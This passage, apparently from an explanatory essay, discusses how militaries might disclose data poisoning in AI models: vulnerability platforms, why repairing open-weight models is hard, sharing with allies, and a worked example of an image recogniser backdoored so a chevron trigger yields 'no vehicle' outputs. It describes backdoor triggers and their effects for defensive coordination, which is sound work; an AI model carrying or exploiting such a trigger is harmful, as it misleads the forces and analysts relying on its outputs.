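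Gold Eagle deals with flaws in software code, but its design could also suit poisoned models. The platform belongs to a research institute sponsored by the Pentagon. The institute's status generally bars it from competing with private industry, so companies have less reason to fear giving it their secrets. It also helped to evaluate TrojAI's detectors. Repair is the harder problem, because a model's maker may have to retrain and retest it, while a software maker can often correct a few lines of code. If the model is open-weight, thousands of people may have copies that its maker can't recall. The delay before disclosure would have to be longer than for software, which leaves more time for a leak.

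Sharing details of data poisoning only among allies reaches the forces most likely to fight together, but leaves out most of the companies, hospitals and neutral states that may have built on the same poisoned data. Even allies may hold back, because an intelligence agency that hopes to exploit a weakness in a rival's copy of a model has a reason not to tell anyone who might fix it.

Forces can share methods much more freely than findings. In May 2026, intelligence and cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published advice on adopting AI agents safely, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* notes. An enemy gains little from reading that forces should limit what an agent can access. But a force cannot learn from a method alone which of its models is poisoned, and a force with few specialists may be unable to apply the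 method.

These approaches work best together. The force that discovers the chevron can immediately tell its allies to stop relying on "no vehicle" outputs from that version of the recogniser, without mentioning chevrons. Patrols and analysts can take over those checks the same day. The force can reveal the trigger only to the supplier and the few allied teams that have to test the repair. With five recipients, the chance of a leak falls from 26% to about 5%. The other allies can learn the details once they have installed the repaired version.
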